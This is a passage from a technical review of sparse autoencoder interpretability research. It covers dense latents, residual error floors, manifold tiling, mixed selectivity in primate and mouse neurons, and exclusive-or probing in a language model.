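Dense units also appear in cross-layer transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict the outputs of a model's feed-forward blocks instead of reconstructing one activation. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025) examined a transcoder with 30 million units and found plausible interpretations for six of the ten densest, including commas, line breaks and words with substantial content. This surprised the researchers, who had expected such a large dictionary to split dense units into sparser ones. They found no pairs of units pointing in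 opposite directions. Even "unlikely to end a sentence" and "possible end of a sentence or clause" had a cosine of only −0.14. A transcoder's atoms describe what the network adds rather than where an activation lies, so there is no reason it would need an opposite pair for each line in activation space.

### Latents whose meaning changes with the text

The context-binding latents are the hardest to reconcile with the idea that each direction has one meaning. In one text, latent 7541 in layer 12 was active on facts about a casino, and its opposite, latent 2009, was active on passages about looking for a buyer. In another text, the same two latents separated healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that such a pair works like a register, a storage slot that records which of the text's topics is active.

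To test whether these directions affect what the model writes, they gave the model passages of at least 400 tokens and collected the phrases that had activated each latent of a pair. The model then continued each passage without steering, with steering towards the first latent, and with steering towards the second. To steer, they removed the pair's subspace from the activation at the last token and added the chosen latent's direction at twice its earlier strength in that passage. A second language model judged whether each continuation was closer to the first latent's phrases, closer to the second's, or unclear.

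The score is the percentage of flips, cases where steering changed the judgement, that went in the intended direction. It was 81.5 percent for one pair in layer 13 and 76.5 percent for one in layer 12. If steering only disturbed the text, about half of the flips should go each way. Sun and colleagues considered only pairs with at least 40 flips. If flips were independent, the chance of 30 or more out of 40 going the right way by luck would be about 1 in 900. The best pairs are therefore unlikely to be ineffective ones that were picked from a large number because they scored well by luck.

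The judge also compared the continuations with phrases that had activated the same latents in other texts. For latents 7541 and 2009, the share of unclear judgements rose from 4 to 71 percent. Across the 11 highest-scoring pairs, the share ranged from 2 to 5 percent with phrases from the same text and from 53 to 80 percent with phrases from other texts.

Sun and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the latents bind to topics, and say the directions might instead encode a general property too abstract for people to recognise. A constant meaning such as "the main point and not the background" could produce all these numbers, because phrases from an unrelated text would have a different subject from the continuation. Running the same comparison on sparse latents with a known, fixed meaning would show how many unclear judgements to expect from a change of text alone.

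If the register interpretation is right, these directions contradict the strong feature hypothesis but not the idea that activations are sums. An SAE could still reconstruct the activation correctly by adding a multiple of the direction. But a fixed label such as "casino" would be wrong in most texts, and an accurate description would have to refer to whatever else the model is representing.

### Dense dictionaries at high L0

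In the cases so far, a few dense latents appear among thousands of sparse ones. Allowing many more latents to be active at once can change the whole dictionary. An SAE allowed k active latents per input could ignore sparsity and learn the k directions along which activations vary most, as principal component analysis does. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* suggests that this solution becomes competitive as k approaches the number of activation dimensions.

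To look for such solutions, the paper measured the average density of the 768 densest latents in SAEs for GPT-2 small, which has 768 dimensions. Many dense latents appeared once k reached about 256, especially at k = 512. At k = 512, adding latents improved the reconstruction much less than at smaller k, deleting a latent affected a wider range of predictions, and the latents seemed less interpretable.

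Part of this follows from arithmetic, because the average density of all latents is k divided by the size of the dictionary. With 2,048 latents, the average must be 12.5 percent at k = 256 and 25 percent at k = 512, so a typical latent is dense whatever the network's code is like. With 32,768 latents and k = 512, the average is only 1.6 percent, so dense latents are not inevitable. If they still form, it is because they reduce the error more than rarer latents would. The activations may contain dense variables, or sparsity may no longer help much when an SAE can use two thirds as many latents on each token as there are dimensions. These results therefore complicate the choice of L0, which a later section discusses, and are weak evidence about the network's code.

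Principal components explain few of the dense latents at ordinary settings. *Antipodal Pairing and Mechanistic Signals in Dense SAE Latents*, another early workshop paper, reported that dense latents align with the main directions of variance. The later study by Sun and colleagues found that one pair of latents with opposite directions reconstructs most of the first principal component, but that the other dense latents lie mostly outside the space spanned by the first five components. Changing the L0 or the dictionary size did not remove the pair or add many more like it.

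### Training dense latents away

Smith and colleagues tried to prevent dense latents by changing the sparsity penalty. For a latent with density f, their penalty is proportional to

f + f²/f₀

The first term is the usual L0 penalty. The second grows with the square of the density and exceeds the first when f is above f₀. With f₀ = 0.1, the penalty is 3.0 for a latent active on half of all tokens, and 0.75 in total for ten latents each active on 5 percent. The ordinary L0 penalty is 0.5 in both cases.

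The SAEs had about 131,000 latents and were trained on layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. The new penalty largely eliminated dense latents, with only a modest loss of reconstruction accuracy, and barely changed the distribution of densities among the other latents. The average interpretability score, weighted by how often each latent fired, stayed the same or improved. Across all the SAEs, denser latents tended to have lower scores.

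The low scores are weak evidence that dense latents are artefacts. The scores depend on written descriptions of the text that activates a latent, and a variable that regulates the model's confidence might have no good description of that kind. Removing dense latents with little loss is also compatible with a dense code, because the penalty falls when an SAE splits one dense latent into several rarer ones. Smith and colleagues raise this possibility and say they are unsure whether dense latents should be removed. In the discussion of *Removing High Frequency Latents from JumpReLU SAEs*, a reader objected that dense latents could be the axes of a dense subspace, and that splitting them would then move the dictionary further from the model's features. One of the researchers replied that something like this was plausible.

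*Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that all the SAEs in Gemma Scope 2, a later and widely available set, were trained with the frequency penalty, which prevented dense latents from forming. The absence of dense latents in these SAEs is therefore not evidence that the underlying language models lack dense features.

Deng, Jin and colleagues take the opposite approach in *Decompose Sparsely Where You Should, Absorb Densely Where You Should Not* and handle dense structure separately. They hypothesise that activations contain a low-dimensional dense component that matters to the model's computation but does not suit a sparse dictionary. They add a small linear path beside the SAE, which can reconstruct a few directions on every token without using any latents. This path would tend to absorb whichever directions reduce the error most, including any that merely combine many sparse features. A drop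 in the number of dense latents would therefore support the existence of a dense subspace, but identifying its variables would take further experiments.

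## Structure that sparse dictionaries leave out or cut into pieces

The dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied show that an SAE can represent some dense structure directly. Other structure that a few active latents can't represent well may stay in the residual, or the SAE may split it among many latents.

### What the residual contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, model an activation as a sparse sum of features plus a dense term:

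x = Σ wᵢyᵢ + Dense(x)

Each yᵢ is a feature direction, and only a few of the strengths wᵢ are nonzero on any given input. The dense term could be Gaussian noise or anything else that does not fit into a low-dimensional subspace. If an SAE has learned only the most common features, its residual contains the dense term, the features it has not learned, and its errors on the features it has learned.

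Engels and colleagues took public SAEs for three language models and fitted a linear map from the activation to the residual. On held-out activations, the map had an R² of 0.15 to 0.72, with lower values for wider SAEs and higher L0. A linear probe for the squared length of the residual did better, with a reported R² of 0.70 to 0.95, although it was lower in the first and last few layers. The reconstructions were about 10 percent too short, but the map does more than correct this shrinkage, because the predicted residual had a cosine of only about 0.5 with the activation.

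Suppose an SAE leaves out a group of directions perpendicular to everything it has learned. The residual is then the projection of x onto those directions, which is a linear function of x. This holds whether the directions carry rare features, a hundred Gaussian variables or the exclusive-or coordinate of a conjunctive code, because "linear" here describes how the residual depends on the activation, not how the activation depends on properties of the text. A high R² when predicting the residual linearly from x is therefore evidence that an SAE leaves out whole directions, but not evidence about what those directions encode.

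The probe for squared length has a similar limit, because it can succeed even when the features are not sparse. Suppose the features are perpendicular and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength sᵢ. The squared length of x is then the sum of sᵢ² over the active features, which equals the dot product of x with Σ sᵢyᵢ. Engels and colleagues report that a linear probe could predict the squared length of the activation itself almost perfectly, and they find this reassuring for the view that activations are sums of one-dimensional features. But a probe would also predict squared length perfectly in the earlier example of 60 yes-or-no variables, half of them true at a time. It would fail for Gaussian variables with mean zero, because their squared length is uncorrelated with any weighted sum of them.

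### The floor in the fitted error

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* also includes a constant error term in its power-law fits and suggests that dense structure might cause it. Engels and colleagues fitted the same form to SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B with an L0 of about 60. They also added the linear prediction of the residual to each reconstruction and measured the variance still unexplained, which they call nonlinear error. As dictionaries grew at a fixed L0, this error stayed roughly constant in the middle layers and fell somewhat in the other layers they examined.

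The fitted constant was higher than the nonlinear error. If both trends continued, even an extremely wide SAE would leave some linearly predictable error. Engels and colleagues interpret this remaining gap as an estimate of the dense term and attribute most of the nonlinear error to mistakes on learned features.

This interpretation assumes that no linear function of x can predict any of those mistakes. Shrinkage breaks this assumption. If a reconstruction is 10 percent too short, the residual is almost linear in x, and the method would count that residual as dense. The interpretation also assumes that the dense term and the missing features are perpendicular to the learned features. Under superposition there may be too few dimensions for that, and some of what is missing would then appear as nonlinear error.

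To check the method, Engels and colleagues used an SAE's reconstructions in place of real activations, so that they knew all the directions. They hid some latents and added two kinds of noise, one to imitate the dense term and the other to imitate the SAE's mistakes. The method's estimates of the two amounts of noise had correlations of 0.98 and 0.90 with the true amounts. They then built activations from 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, with about 100 active at a time, and the method failed even without noise. The method therefore works on directions arranged like an SAE's atoms, but nobody knows whether a language model's features are arranged that way.

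Researchers extrapolate the constant from the dictionary sizes they have trained, so even a good fit does not prove that the error at the floor is irreducible. If part of the error declined very slowly and the rest followed a steeper curve, the slow part would be hard to tell from a constant. In the earlier control experiment with Gaussian data, for example, the error fell so slowly that a dictionary 100 times larger would reduce it by only 17 percent.

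The floor also depends on training choices. The nonlinear error fell when L0 was higher, so part of it reflects the limit on active latents. When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a greedy search for the best latents, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent but the nonlinear part hardly changed, so a poor encoder is unlikely to be the main cause. The search used the same dictionary, however, and a better one might still lower the error.

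There is modest evidence that the linear and nonlinear parts of the residual differ in kind. Engels and colleagues split the residual of one SAE into these two parts, which were about equal in size, and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the nonlinear part left 59 percent of the variance unexplained, compared with 54 percent for the linear part, and its latents scored about five points lower for interpretability. Adding either part back to the reconstruction improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size, so both parts are relevant to the model.

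### Why sparsity can remove dense variation

Sparsity alone can push dense variation into the residual, even if the dictionary contains every direction it needs. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for a simple model of text that contains reasoning. Such text often includes stable cues, such as the word "wait", while its wording and steps vary in many ways. They write the activation as

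h = av₁ + bg

The direction v₁ represents the cue. The vector g is Gaussian, with an average squared length of 1, and spreads evenly over k − 1 other directions. All k directions are perpendicular to each other, and the dictionary has one atom for each.

Because the atoms are perpendicular, the loss separates into one problem for each direction. If the activation extends a distance x along an atom, the best latent value z minimises (x − z)² + λ|z|. The solution moves x towards zero by λ/2, or sets it to zero if it is already closer than that. (This version allows negative latents.) The cue therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2 however large k is. Each of the other directions has a typical strength of only b/√(k − 1), which falls below the threshold as k grows. The expected squared length of what the latents recover from bg is at most

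b² × √(2/π) × exp(−u²/2)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

When a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, the cue always keeps 0.75 of its strength. The latents recover about 24 percent of the variation's squared length if it spreads over ten directions, but only about 0.24 percent if the same total amount of variation spreads over 100.

For TopK, Ma and colleagues prove that the recovered share is at most a constant times K log(k)/k, where K is the number of latents allowed and k is the number of directions. Calculating the share directly for 32 latents and 1,000 directions gives about 20 percent. TopK loses the rest because there are many more directions than allowed latents. The L1 penalty causes loss because each direction is weak, so it would also remove a rare feature with a strength below λ/2.

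Whether dense variation disappears or is spread over many latents depends on its strength in each direction and on the size of the dictionary. In the simulation by Makelov and colleagues, Gaussian scatter had variance 1 in every dimension, and an SAE with 1,000 random atoms lowered its loss by reconstructing it. The result from Ma and colleagues seems to conflict with this, but they fix the total variation, so each direction gets weaker as the number of directions grows.

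Ma and colleagues tested latents that a common method would label as reasoning features. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between reasoning text and ordinary web text. They then inserted a few of each latent's strongest tokens into the web text. This raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the latents by at least 0.2 standard deviations, depending on the combination. With a cutoff of 0.8, the share was 23 to 66 percent across the 14 main combinations.

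A language model wrote counterexamples for 248 of the latents that did not respond to inserted tokens. Some were texts that activated the latent but contained no reasoning, and others paraphrased reasoning so that it no longer activated the latent. None of the 248 latents met the criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of a worked problem.

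These results are good evidence against the labels but weak evidence for the theorem. The selection method tends to pick latents that respond to cue words because reasoning text contains more of them, and it would do so even if the SAE had kept all the other variation. The network might also have no single direction for reasoning. A more direct test would balance the cue words between the two kinds of text and compare how well probes detect reasoning in the residual and in the reconstruction. Ma and colleagues present the theory as motivation for their experiments, not as a full account of SAE training.

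### Covering a circle with many latents

An SAE may also keep a continuous variable but divide it among many latents. The best-known examples are the days of the week and the months of the year, which *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) found arranged in circles in the activations of language models. A circle lies in a plane, so two coordinates describe each point on it. Because latents cannot be negative, an SAE can represent these coordinates with four atoms, one for each direction along two perpendicular axes.

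Adding more atoms lowers the L1 penalty. The table gives the average penalty for exactly reconstructing a circle of radius 1 when the atoms are evenly spaced and each point uses only the two nearest. The minimum possible penalty is 1.

| Atoms | Average L1 penalty | Share of the circle on which each latent is active |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 50% |
| 8 | 1.05 | 25% |
| 24 | 1.01 | 8% |

An SAE's single-pass encoder can only approximate the codes with eight and 24 atoms, but the incentive to use more atoms remains. In *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025) trained SAEs with an L1 penalty on such a circle. The circle is a manifold, a smooth shape such as a curve or surface, formed here by the activations that one continuous variable produces. The loss kept falling slightly until the dictionary had dozens of latents,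 each active on a short arc, a pattern called tiling.

Michaud and colleagues ask how many latents an SAE would spend on each feature. They assume that every latent serves only one feature and that different features lie in perpendicular subspaces. The total loss is then

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs and Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on it when nᵢ latents represent it. An ordinary yes-or-no feature gains nothing after its first latent. On a manifold, the loss may keep falling, for example in proportion to n^(−β). A small gain on a very common manifold can outweigh a large gain on a rare feature, so extra latents may go to finer tiles instead of new features.

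The number of features found depends on how quickly features become rare. If the feature of rank i has a frequency proportional to i^(−(1+α)), and every feature follows the same loss curve, the number found grows in proportion to dictionary size when α is less than β, but only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)) for N latents when β is less than α. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, a dictionary ten times larger would find only about 5.4 times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents found 3 million features and used nearly all its remaining latents on that manifold.

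Nobody knows α or β for a real language model. Michaud and colleagues also found that the loss levelled off early when the points varied in distance from the origin as well as in angle, probably because ReLU latents have straight boundaries. A straight boundary can cut off an arc of any size on a circle of fixed radius, but when the radius varies, one that selects a narrow range of angles for long vectors misses the short ones. The wedges of TopK latents may not have this limit. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether tiling wastes many latents in practice.

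### Groups of latents in a language model

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a manifold. In capture, a small fixed group of atoms spans the manifold's subspace, and the same latents reconstruct every point. In shattering, nearly separate sets of latents cover different regions of the manifold. In dilution, the sets overlap, but no small group accounts for the whole shape.

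On synthetic data with 48 known manifolds in 128 dimensions, the results of TopK SAEs depended on k, the number of latents allowed per input. The SAEs shattered the manifolds when k was very small, captured them best at around k = 4, and diluted them at larger k. An SAE that could capture a manifold can therefore fail to do so if it is allowed too few or too many latents per input.

Bhalla and colleagues trained five types of SAE on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and analysed those that explained more than 85 percent of the variance. For each of several manifolds, including days, colours and temperatures, they added latents one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The explained variance levelled off only when the number of latents was much larger than the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which indicates dilution. Non-negative latents need at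 least three atoms to represent a circle around the origin, so the paper's definition of capture is slightly too strict for them, but this cannot explain a large excess.

Individual latents often responded to a limited range of values. In the plane that represents the weekdays, different latents were strongest near different days. The latents for years divide up a range less clearly. Many responded to the last digit, so they fired once every ten years, while others carried information about the decade. Two discrete variables, a digit and a decade, would describe that pattern at least as well as one continuous variable.

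To find the pieces of a manifold that are spread over a dictionary, Bhalla and colleagues fitted a model that gives each pair of latents a coupling. After allowing for how often each latent fires, the coupling is positive if the two tend to fire together and negative if they tend to exclude each other. In a test with only three latents per manifold, the couplings correctly grouped the latents for colours, days and temperature, but the cosine similarities between atoms did not. On a whole SAE, the method also found a group of latents for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They still call such grouping unreliable, because some latents respond to more than one manifold.

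### Circles made of separate features

A network can arrange the months in a circle without storing the month as a continuous variable. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained a small network to compress records of which common words, out of 10,000, appeared in passages of Wikipedia. Each month was a separate yes-or-no input, but the network arranged the 12 month directions in a circle. It saved capacity by giving overlapping directions to words that occur together, and January appears with December and February more often than with August. A linear decoder could still recover the separate months with an R² of 0.98. When the network had enough dimensions, the directions became nearly perpendicular and the circle disappeared.

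Other circles do represent a continuous quantity. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock, using data in which no two inputs were correlated. The network represented sines and cosines of the numbers. Its accuracy was 94 percent when the researchers kept only the directions for these sines and cosines, and 3 percent when they removed those directions. The researchers propose checking whether a circle matches the pattern of which features occur together. If there is no such pattern, the network probably computes with the circle itself.

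Giving each month its own atom is correct if the months are separate features. If the network instead stores the month as an angle, the 12 latents are tiles that cut one variable into pieces. Bhalla and colleagues found that moving an activation from the average for Wednesday towards the average for Thursday smoothly changed the model's predictions. This shows that the positions in between matter to the model, but moving between two separate features could also change the predictions smoothly.

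Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, 2026) argue that features with correlated strengths can produce a manifold even when their directions do not overlap. For example, if dates near the end of March activate both a March feature and an April feature, the activation moves along a curve as the date changes. In embedding models, which convert a whole text into one vector, they found small sets of latents that reproduced manifolds of dates and colours. Tiles could also reproduce these manifolds, so the result shows that separate features are sufficient to explain them, but not that the models use such features.

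Their main evidence for a fixed list of features is that atoms persist as dictionaries grow. About 70 percent of atoms in SAEs with 4,096 latents had a match, defined as a cosine of at least 0.7, in each of five larger SAEs. Atoms that tile a circle would also pass this test. If a larger SAE replaced eight evenly spaced atoms with 24, each old atom would be within 7.5 degrees of a new one, which is a cosine of at least 0.99.

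The same geometry weakens a suggestion by Bhalla and colleagues that equally good tilings explain why SAEs trained from different starting points disagree. If two SAEs each tile a circle with eight evenly spaced atoms, each atom in one is at most 22.5 degrees from the nearest atom in the other. That is a cosine of at least 0.92, well above the cutoff of 0.7 that Paulo and Belrose used. Manifolds with more dimensions leave more room for disagreement.

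### Tiles and conjunctions

Tiling and splitting by conjunction both produce many narrow latents, but a tile depends on one variable, while a conjunction latent depends on at least two. A latent for "red triangle" stops firing if the triangle becomes a circle, even if the colour stays the same. A tile for Tuesday stops firing and another starts when the day changes to Wednesday, even if nothing else in the text changes.

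The number of possible conjunctions multiplies with each new variable, while the number of tiles depends on how finely the SAE divides a single variable. In the earlier additive example, the atoms for "red triangle" and "red circle" keep a cosine of 0.5 however large the dictionary is, but the cosine between neighbouring tiles on a circle rises from 0.71 with eight tiles to 0.97 with 24.

For an additive code, one atom per variable could replace the conjunction latents. The tiles of a circle span a plane, so no single atom can replace them, and the natural replacement is a small group of atoms whose strengths vary together. Tiling can also occur without a conjunctive code, since a network can add a point on a circle to its other features.

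An SAE can produce tiles and conjunctions together. If it had a separate latent for each weekday in each language, ten languages would require 70 latents. Varying the day within one language would reveal the tiles, and varying the language for a single day would reveal the conjunctions.

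## Direct measurements of mixed selectivity in brains and language models

To look for mixing without fitting a dictionary, researchers can vary two or more known properties in every combination and test whether their effects add. Neuroscientists have done this far more often than language model researchers, so most of the controlled evidence comes from brains.

### Dimensionality in the prefrontal cortex

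In the 2013 study by Rigotti and colleagues, two monkeys memorised sequences of two pictures, each showing a different object from a set of four, while electrodes recorded 237 cells in the lateral prefrontal cortex. In one version of the task, the monkey then judged whether a second sequence matched the first. In the other, it had to pick out the two objects in the right order. Combining the two versions with the 12 possible sequences gives 24 conditions.

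There are about 16.8 million ways to divide 24 conditions into two groups. Rigotti and colleagues estimated the dimensionality of the population's activity from how many of these divisions a linear readout could make. As they included more cells, the estimate came close to its maximum of 24. It stayed far lower for a simulated population in which each cell responded to only one variable: the task version, the first object or the second object.

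If the three variables add, the average response in each condition is a baseline plus one vector for each variable. Relative to a reference condition, the task version contributes one independent vector and each object contributes three, so the 24 averages span at most eight dimensions. A linear readout can then perform at most about 780,000 of the divisions, or less than 5 percent. Linear mixing can't produce more than these eight dimensions, so the extra dimensions have to come from nonlinear mixing.

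The extra dimensions also seem to matter for behaviour. When the monkeys made mistakes, the dimensionality fell, although Rigotti and colleagues could still decode which objects the monkeys had seen.

This is good evidence of a conjunctive code. A sparse SAE fit could not have provided this evidence, because a dictionary with one atom per condition would fit an additive code just as sparsely. But the experiment varied only three variables, so it cannot show how many the cortex encodes at once in ordinary life.

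### How many cells mix nonlinearly

A population can have high dimensionality even if only some of its cells mix variables nonlinearly. In *More Prominent Nonlinear Mixed Selectivity in the Dorsolateral Prefrontal than Posterior Parietal Cortex*, Dang, Li and colleagues (2022) counted such cells in two monkeys. A white square appeared at one of nine locations, and a second square appeared three seconds later. The monkey had to keep its gaze still if both squares were in the same place, and look at the second square otherwise.

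For each cell, Dang and colleagues tested for an interaction between a square's location and whether it came first or second. They found this interaction in 35 of 404 prefrontal cells (8.7 percent) and 29 of 654 parietal cells (4.4 percent). The prefrontal share remained higher when they compared samples of cells that were equally selective overall.

They describe this amount of nonlinear mixing as "limited", and even that may overstate it. They counted an interaction as significant if its p-value was below 0.05. If every cell were purely additive, about 5 percent would still pass that cutoff by chance, or about 20 prefrontal cells and 33 parietal ones. The parietal count is therefore no higher than chance, and the prefrontal count exceeds chance by about 15 cells. But some cells had as few as six trials per location, so the test could easily have missed weak interactions.

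The population as a whole also looked close to additive. Dang and colleagues reduced the activity to three dimensions and found that the locations of the first squares lay roughly in one plane and those of the second squares roughly in another. If location and order add, one plane is a shifted copy of the other and the angle between them is zero. They found very little rotation between the planes, although the code could still have stretched or rearranged the locations within a plane.

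Unlike Rigotti and colleagues, they found no appreciable difference in nonlinear mixing between correct and incorrect trials. But the mixing in the prefrontal cortex grew stronger during a session, as the monkeys learned where squares were likely to appear. So the amount of mixing seems to depend on the brain area, the task and the animal's experience, and there is no single brain figure to compare with a language model's.

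### Why conjunctions help with noise

Johnston and colleagues argued in 2020 that noise in brain cells gives the brain a reason to use conjunctive codes. They found that in many cases a conjunctive code produces orders of magnitude fewer decoding errors than an additive code that uses the same number of spikes.

To see why, suppose there are K variables and both codes have the same total squared activity, P. The first code has a cell for each value of each variable, so K cells are active, each at strength √(P/K). Changing one variable switches one cell off and another on, which moves the activity a distance of √(2P/K). The second code has a cell for each combination of values, so only one cell is active, at strength √P. Any change moves the activity a distance of √(2P), which is √K times as far. This larger distance makes the same noise less likely to turn one pattern into another.

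For example, suppose there are two yes-or-no variables, and the noise level puts the closest patterns in the first code four standard deviations apart. At that noise level, an ideal decoder gets the combination wrong 4.5 percent of the time with the first code and less than 0.7 percent with the second. But for ten yes-or-no variables, the second code needs 1,024 cells, while the first needs only 20.

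Language models don't have random spikes, but interference between overlapping features resembles noise, so training might favor some conjunctions for the same reason. The resulting code could still be sparse, like the second code in this example, which has only one active cell per input.

### Variables that change together

A cell can appear to mix two variables when it responds to only one of them. Suppose a cell is active whenever a mouse runs, and the mouse spends 80 percent of its time in the centre of an arena running, but 20 percent of its time near the walls. The cell will be active four times as often in the centre, as though it also encoded location. The difference disappears if we look only at moments when the mouse is running.

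Pospelov, Ivashkina and colleagues (2026), in *INTENSE*, looked for this problem in recordings from the hippocampus of 16 freely moving mice. They compared each neuron's activity with 17 variables, including position, speed, head direction and contact with objects. About 26 percent of neurons responded to at least one variable, and 19 percent of those, or only about 5 percent of all neurons, appeared to respond to two or more.

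Many of the variables were closely related. Speed, rest, walking and running, for example, were significantly related to one another in at least 92 percent of sessions. Pospelov and colleagues therefore measured how much information a neuron's activity gave about one variable when another was known. They also used fixed rules for variables that nearly duplicate each other, such as freezing and rest. With these corrections, they reclassified a large fraction of the apparently mixed neurons.

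The size of the reduction depends partly on those rules, which determine in advance which of two overlapping variables a neuron's response is attributed to. The corrections also concern how many variables a neuron responds to, not whether the effects of those variables add. A neuron that truly responds to both speed and position could still combine them linearly.

This problem affects the monkey experiments less, because the experimenters chose which combinations to show. In ordinary text, as in the behaviour of a freely moving mouse, features tend to occur together. A neuron that responds to legal language will also seem to respond to formal tone and long sentences, unless researchers find or write texts that separate the three.

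Correlation with an unlisted variable can even produce an apparent interaction between the listed ones. Suppose a neuron responds only to basketball. Texts that mention only a Michael or only a Jordan are rarely about basketball, but texts about Michael Jordan usually are. If we list only the first name and the surname as variables, the neuron appears to encode their conjunction. Adding basketball to the list lets us see that the neuron encodes a single variable.

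### Sparse autoencoders on neural recordings

Very little work applies modern SAEs to neural recordings, and the closest example applies one to a network trained on them. *Beyond Black Boxes* (Freeman, Shamash and colleagues, 2025) examines a transformer that other researchers had trained on recordings from 256 mice. The transformer predicts what a mouse saw or did from activity in the mouse's visual cortex. Freeman and colleagues trained a TopK SAE with 192 latents on the 64-dimensional vectors that enter the transformer's final readout.

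With 20 latents active at a time, the SAE explained 88.5 percent of the variance. An average latent was therefore active on about 10 percent of inputs, around the usual cutoff for calling a latent dense. The network's accuracy at identifying moving stripes fell from about 45 percent to just above 40 percent when it used the SAE's reconstruction.

The stripes moved in one of eight directions at one of five speeds, or temporal frequencies, giving 40 combinations. Freeman and colleagues show a group of 14 latents that responded mainly to stripes moving in one direction at certain frequencies. These latents could be features of the network or conjunctions that the SAE made from separate codes for direction and frequency.

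The median latent was much broader, responding to 16 of the 40 combinations (40 percent), compared with 90 percent for the network's own units. A latent for a single direction would respond to five combinations, one for a single frequency to eight, and one for an exact pair to only one. Most latents were therefore more selective than the network's units but did not look like narrow conjunctions.

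The method may have made the latents' responses look broader than they were. Freeman and colleagues plotted each latent's activity against the network's predicted probabilities for each direction and frequency, rather than against the stripes the mouse saw. When the network's prediction is uncertain, it spreads over several combinations of direction and frequency, and so does the latent's apparent response.

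The narrow latents may be artefacts. The network predicts direction and frequency with a linear readout, so it needs only an additive code for them at this layer, and an SAE can save latents by merging the two. But cells in the visual cortex may already combine direction and frequency. If a cell's response is the product of its preferences for each, the two do not add, and the network could pass this conjunction on.

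We could decide between these explanations without the SAE by averaging the network's activations for each of the 40 combinations. These averages would span at most 12 dimensions, counting the baseline, if the code were additive, and up to 40 if it were fully conjunctive. Freeman and colleagues showed that deleting the latents associated with a variable harmed the network's predictions of that variable, but this would also happen if the latents encoded conjunctions, because each would carry information about both variables.

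Zhou and Klindt tested a different prediction, without fitting a sparse dictionary, on recordings from 58 cells in one macaque and 110 in another. If individual cells encode the true variables behind natural images, cells with a clear meaning in one animal should have counterparts in the other. Using responses to 3,200 images, they calculated each cell's interpretability score and its highest correlation with any cell in the other monkey.

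The correlation between the two measures was 0.158 in one direction (p = 0.10) and 0.135 in the other (p = 0.31). Neither was statistically significant, and each accounts for less than 3 percent of the variation. The prediction held more clearly in vision models, where the correlation was positive for all 12 comparisons between networks. Even a strong correlation in the monkeys could have had another explanation, because noisy cells are harder to interpret and to match. The monkey recordings therefore provide little evidence for or against a sparse code in the cortex.

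### Reading exclusive-or from a language model

Experiments in 2024 produced more direct evidence of non-additive coding in the language model LLaMA-2-13B. They used 3,000 statements such as "The city of Oslo is not in Venezuela". Half of the statements contained "not", and each began with "Alice:" or "Bob:". The experimenter recorded the layer 14 activation at the final full stop, trained linear probes on 80 percent of the statements and tested them on the rest.

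A probe could detect almost perfectly whether exactly one of two things was true: Alice was speaking, or the statement contained "not". The model has no obvious use for this exclusive-or. Probes could also detect the exclusive-or of other unrelated properties, such as whether a passage ended with "true" or "false" and then with "banana" or "shed". A purely additive code does not allow this, so these properties must interact in the model's activations.

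The interaction does not arise from the architecture alone. When the experimenter shuffled the model's weights, probes could still detect the speaker and the word "not", but their accuracy on the exclusive-or was no better than 75 percent. A probe can reach that score without any interaction by detecting whether at least one of the properties is present, which gives the right answer for three of the four combinations and the wrong one when both are present.

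This baseline also matters for an early attempt to repeat the result in another model. Probes in that model detected the speaker and the sentiment of a product review with more than 90 percent accuracy each, but reached only 75 percent on the exclusive-or of the two. The researcher called this finding preliminary, but if it is right, not every pair of properties has an interaction that a probe can read.

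The interaction can also be small even when accuracy is high. In LLaMA-2-13B, the word "not" and the speaker lay along the first and third principal components of the activations, while the exclusive-or appeared only from about the sixth component onwards.

Suppose two independent properties, each true half of the time, have perpendicular directions of length 1, and their exclusive-or has a third direction of length ε. The exclusive-or then accounts for ε²/(2 + ε²) of the variance, or about 0.5 percent if ε is 0.1. A probe could read it perfectly if the activations have little noise in that direction. But reconstructing it would barely reduce an SAE's error, so the dictionary could have no latent for an interaction that a probe reads easily.

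However, many small interactions can add up. The example with 60 independent yes-or-no variables has 1,770 pairs. If each pair had its own perpendicular exclusive-or direction with ε = 0.1, the interactions would together make up about 23 percent of the variance. Each one would be too weak to justify a latent, so most of that variance would probably end up in the residual. The experiments tested only a few pairs, so it is unknown whether anything like this happens in a real model.

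### What probes reveal when they are moved

If interactions were as strong as the properties themselves, linear probes should often fail on new kinds of text. Suppose we train a probe for property A only on texts that lack property B. On those texts, A and the exclusive-or of A and B are identical, so the probe relies on both directions. When B is present, the exclusive-or is the opposite of A. With the lengths used above, the gap between the probe's scores for texts with and without A then falls from 1 + ε² to 1 − ε². If ε is 1, the gap falls from 2 to 0, whereas if ε is 0.1, it only falls from 1.01 to 0.99.

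In LLaMA-2-13B, a probe trained to separate true from false statements using only Alice's statements also worked on Bob's. This indicates that truth and speaker did not interact strongly, but it does not rule out a moderate interaction.

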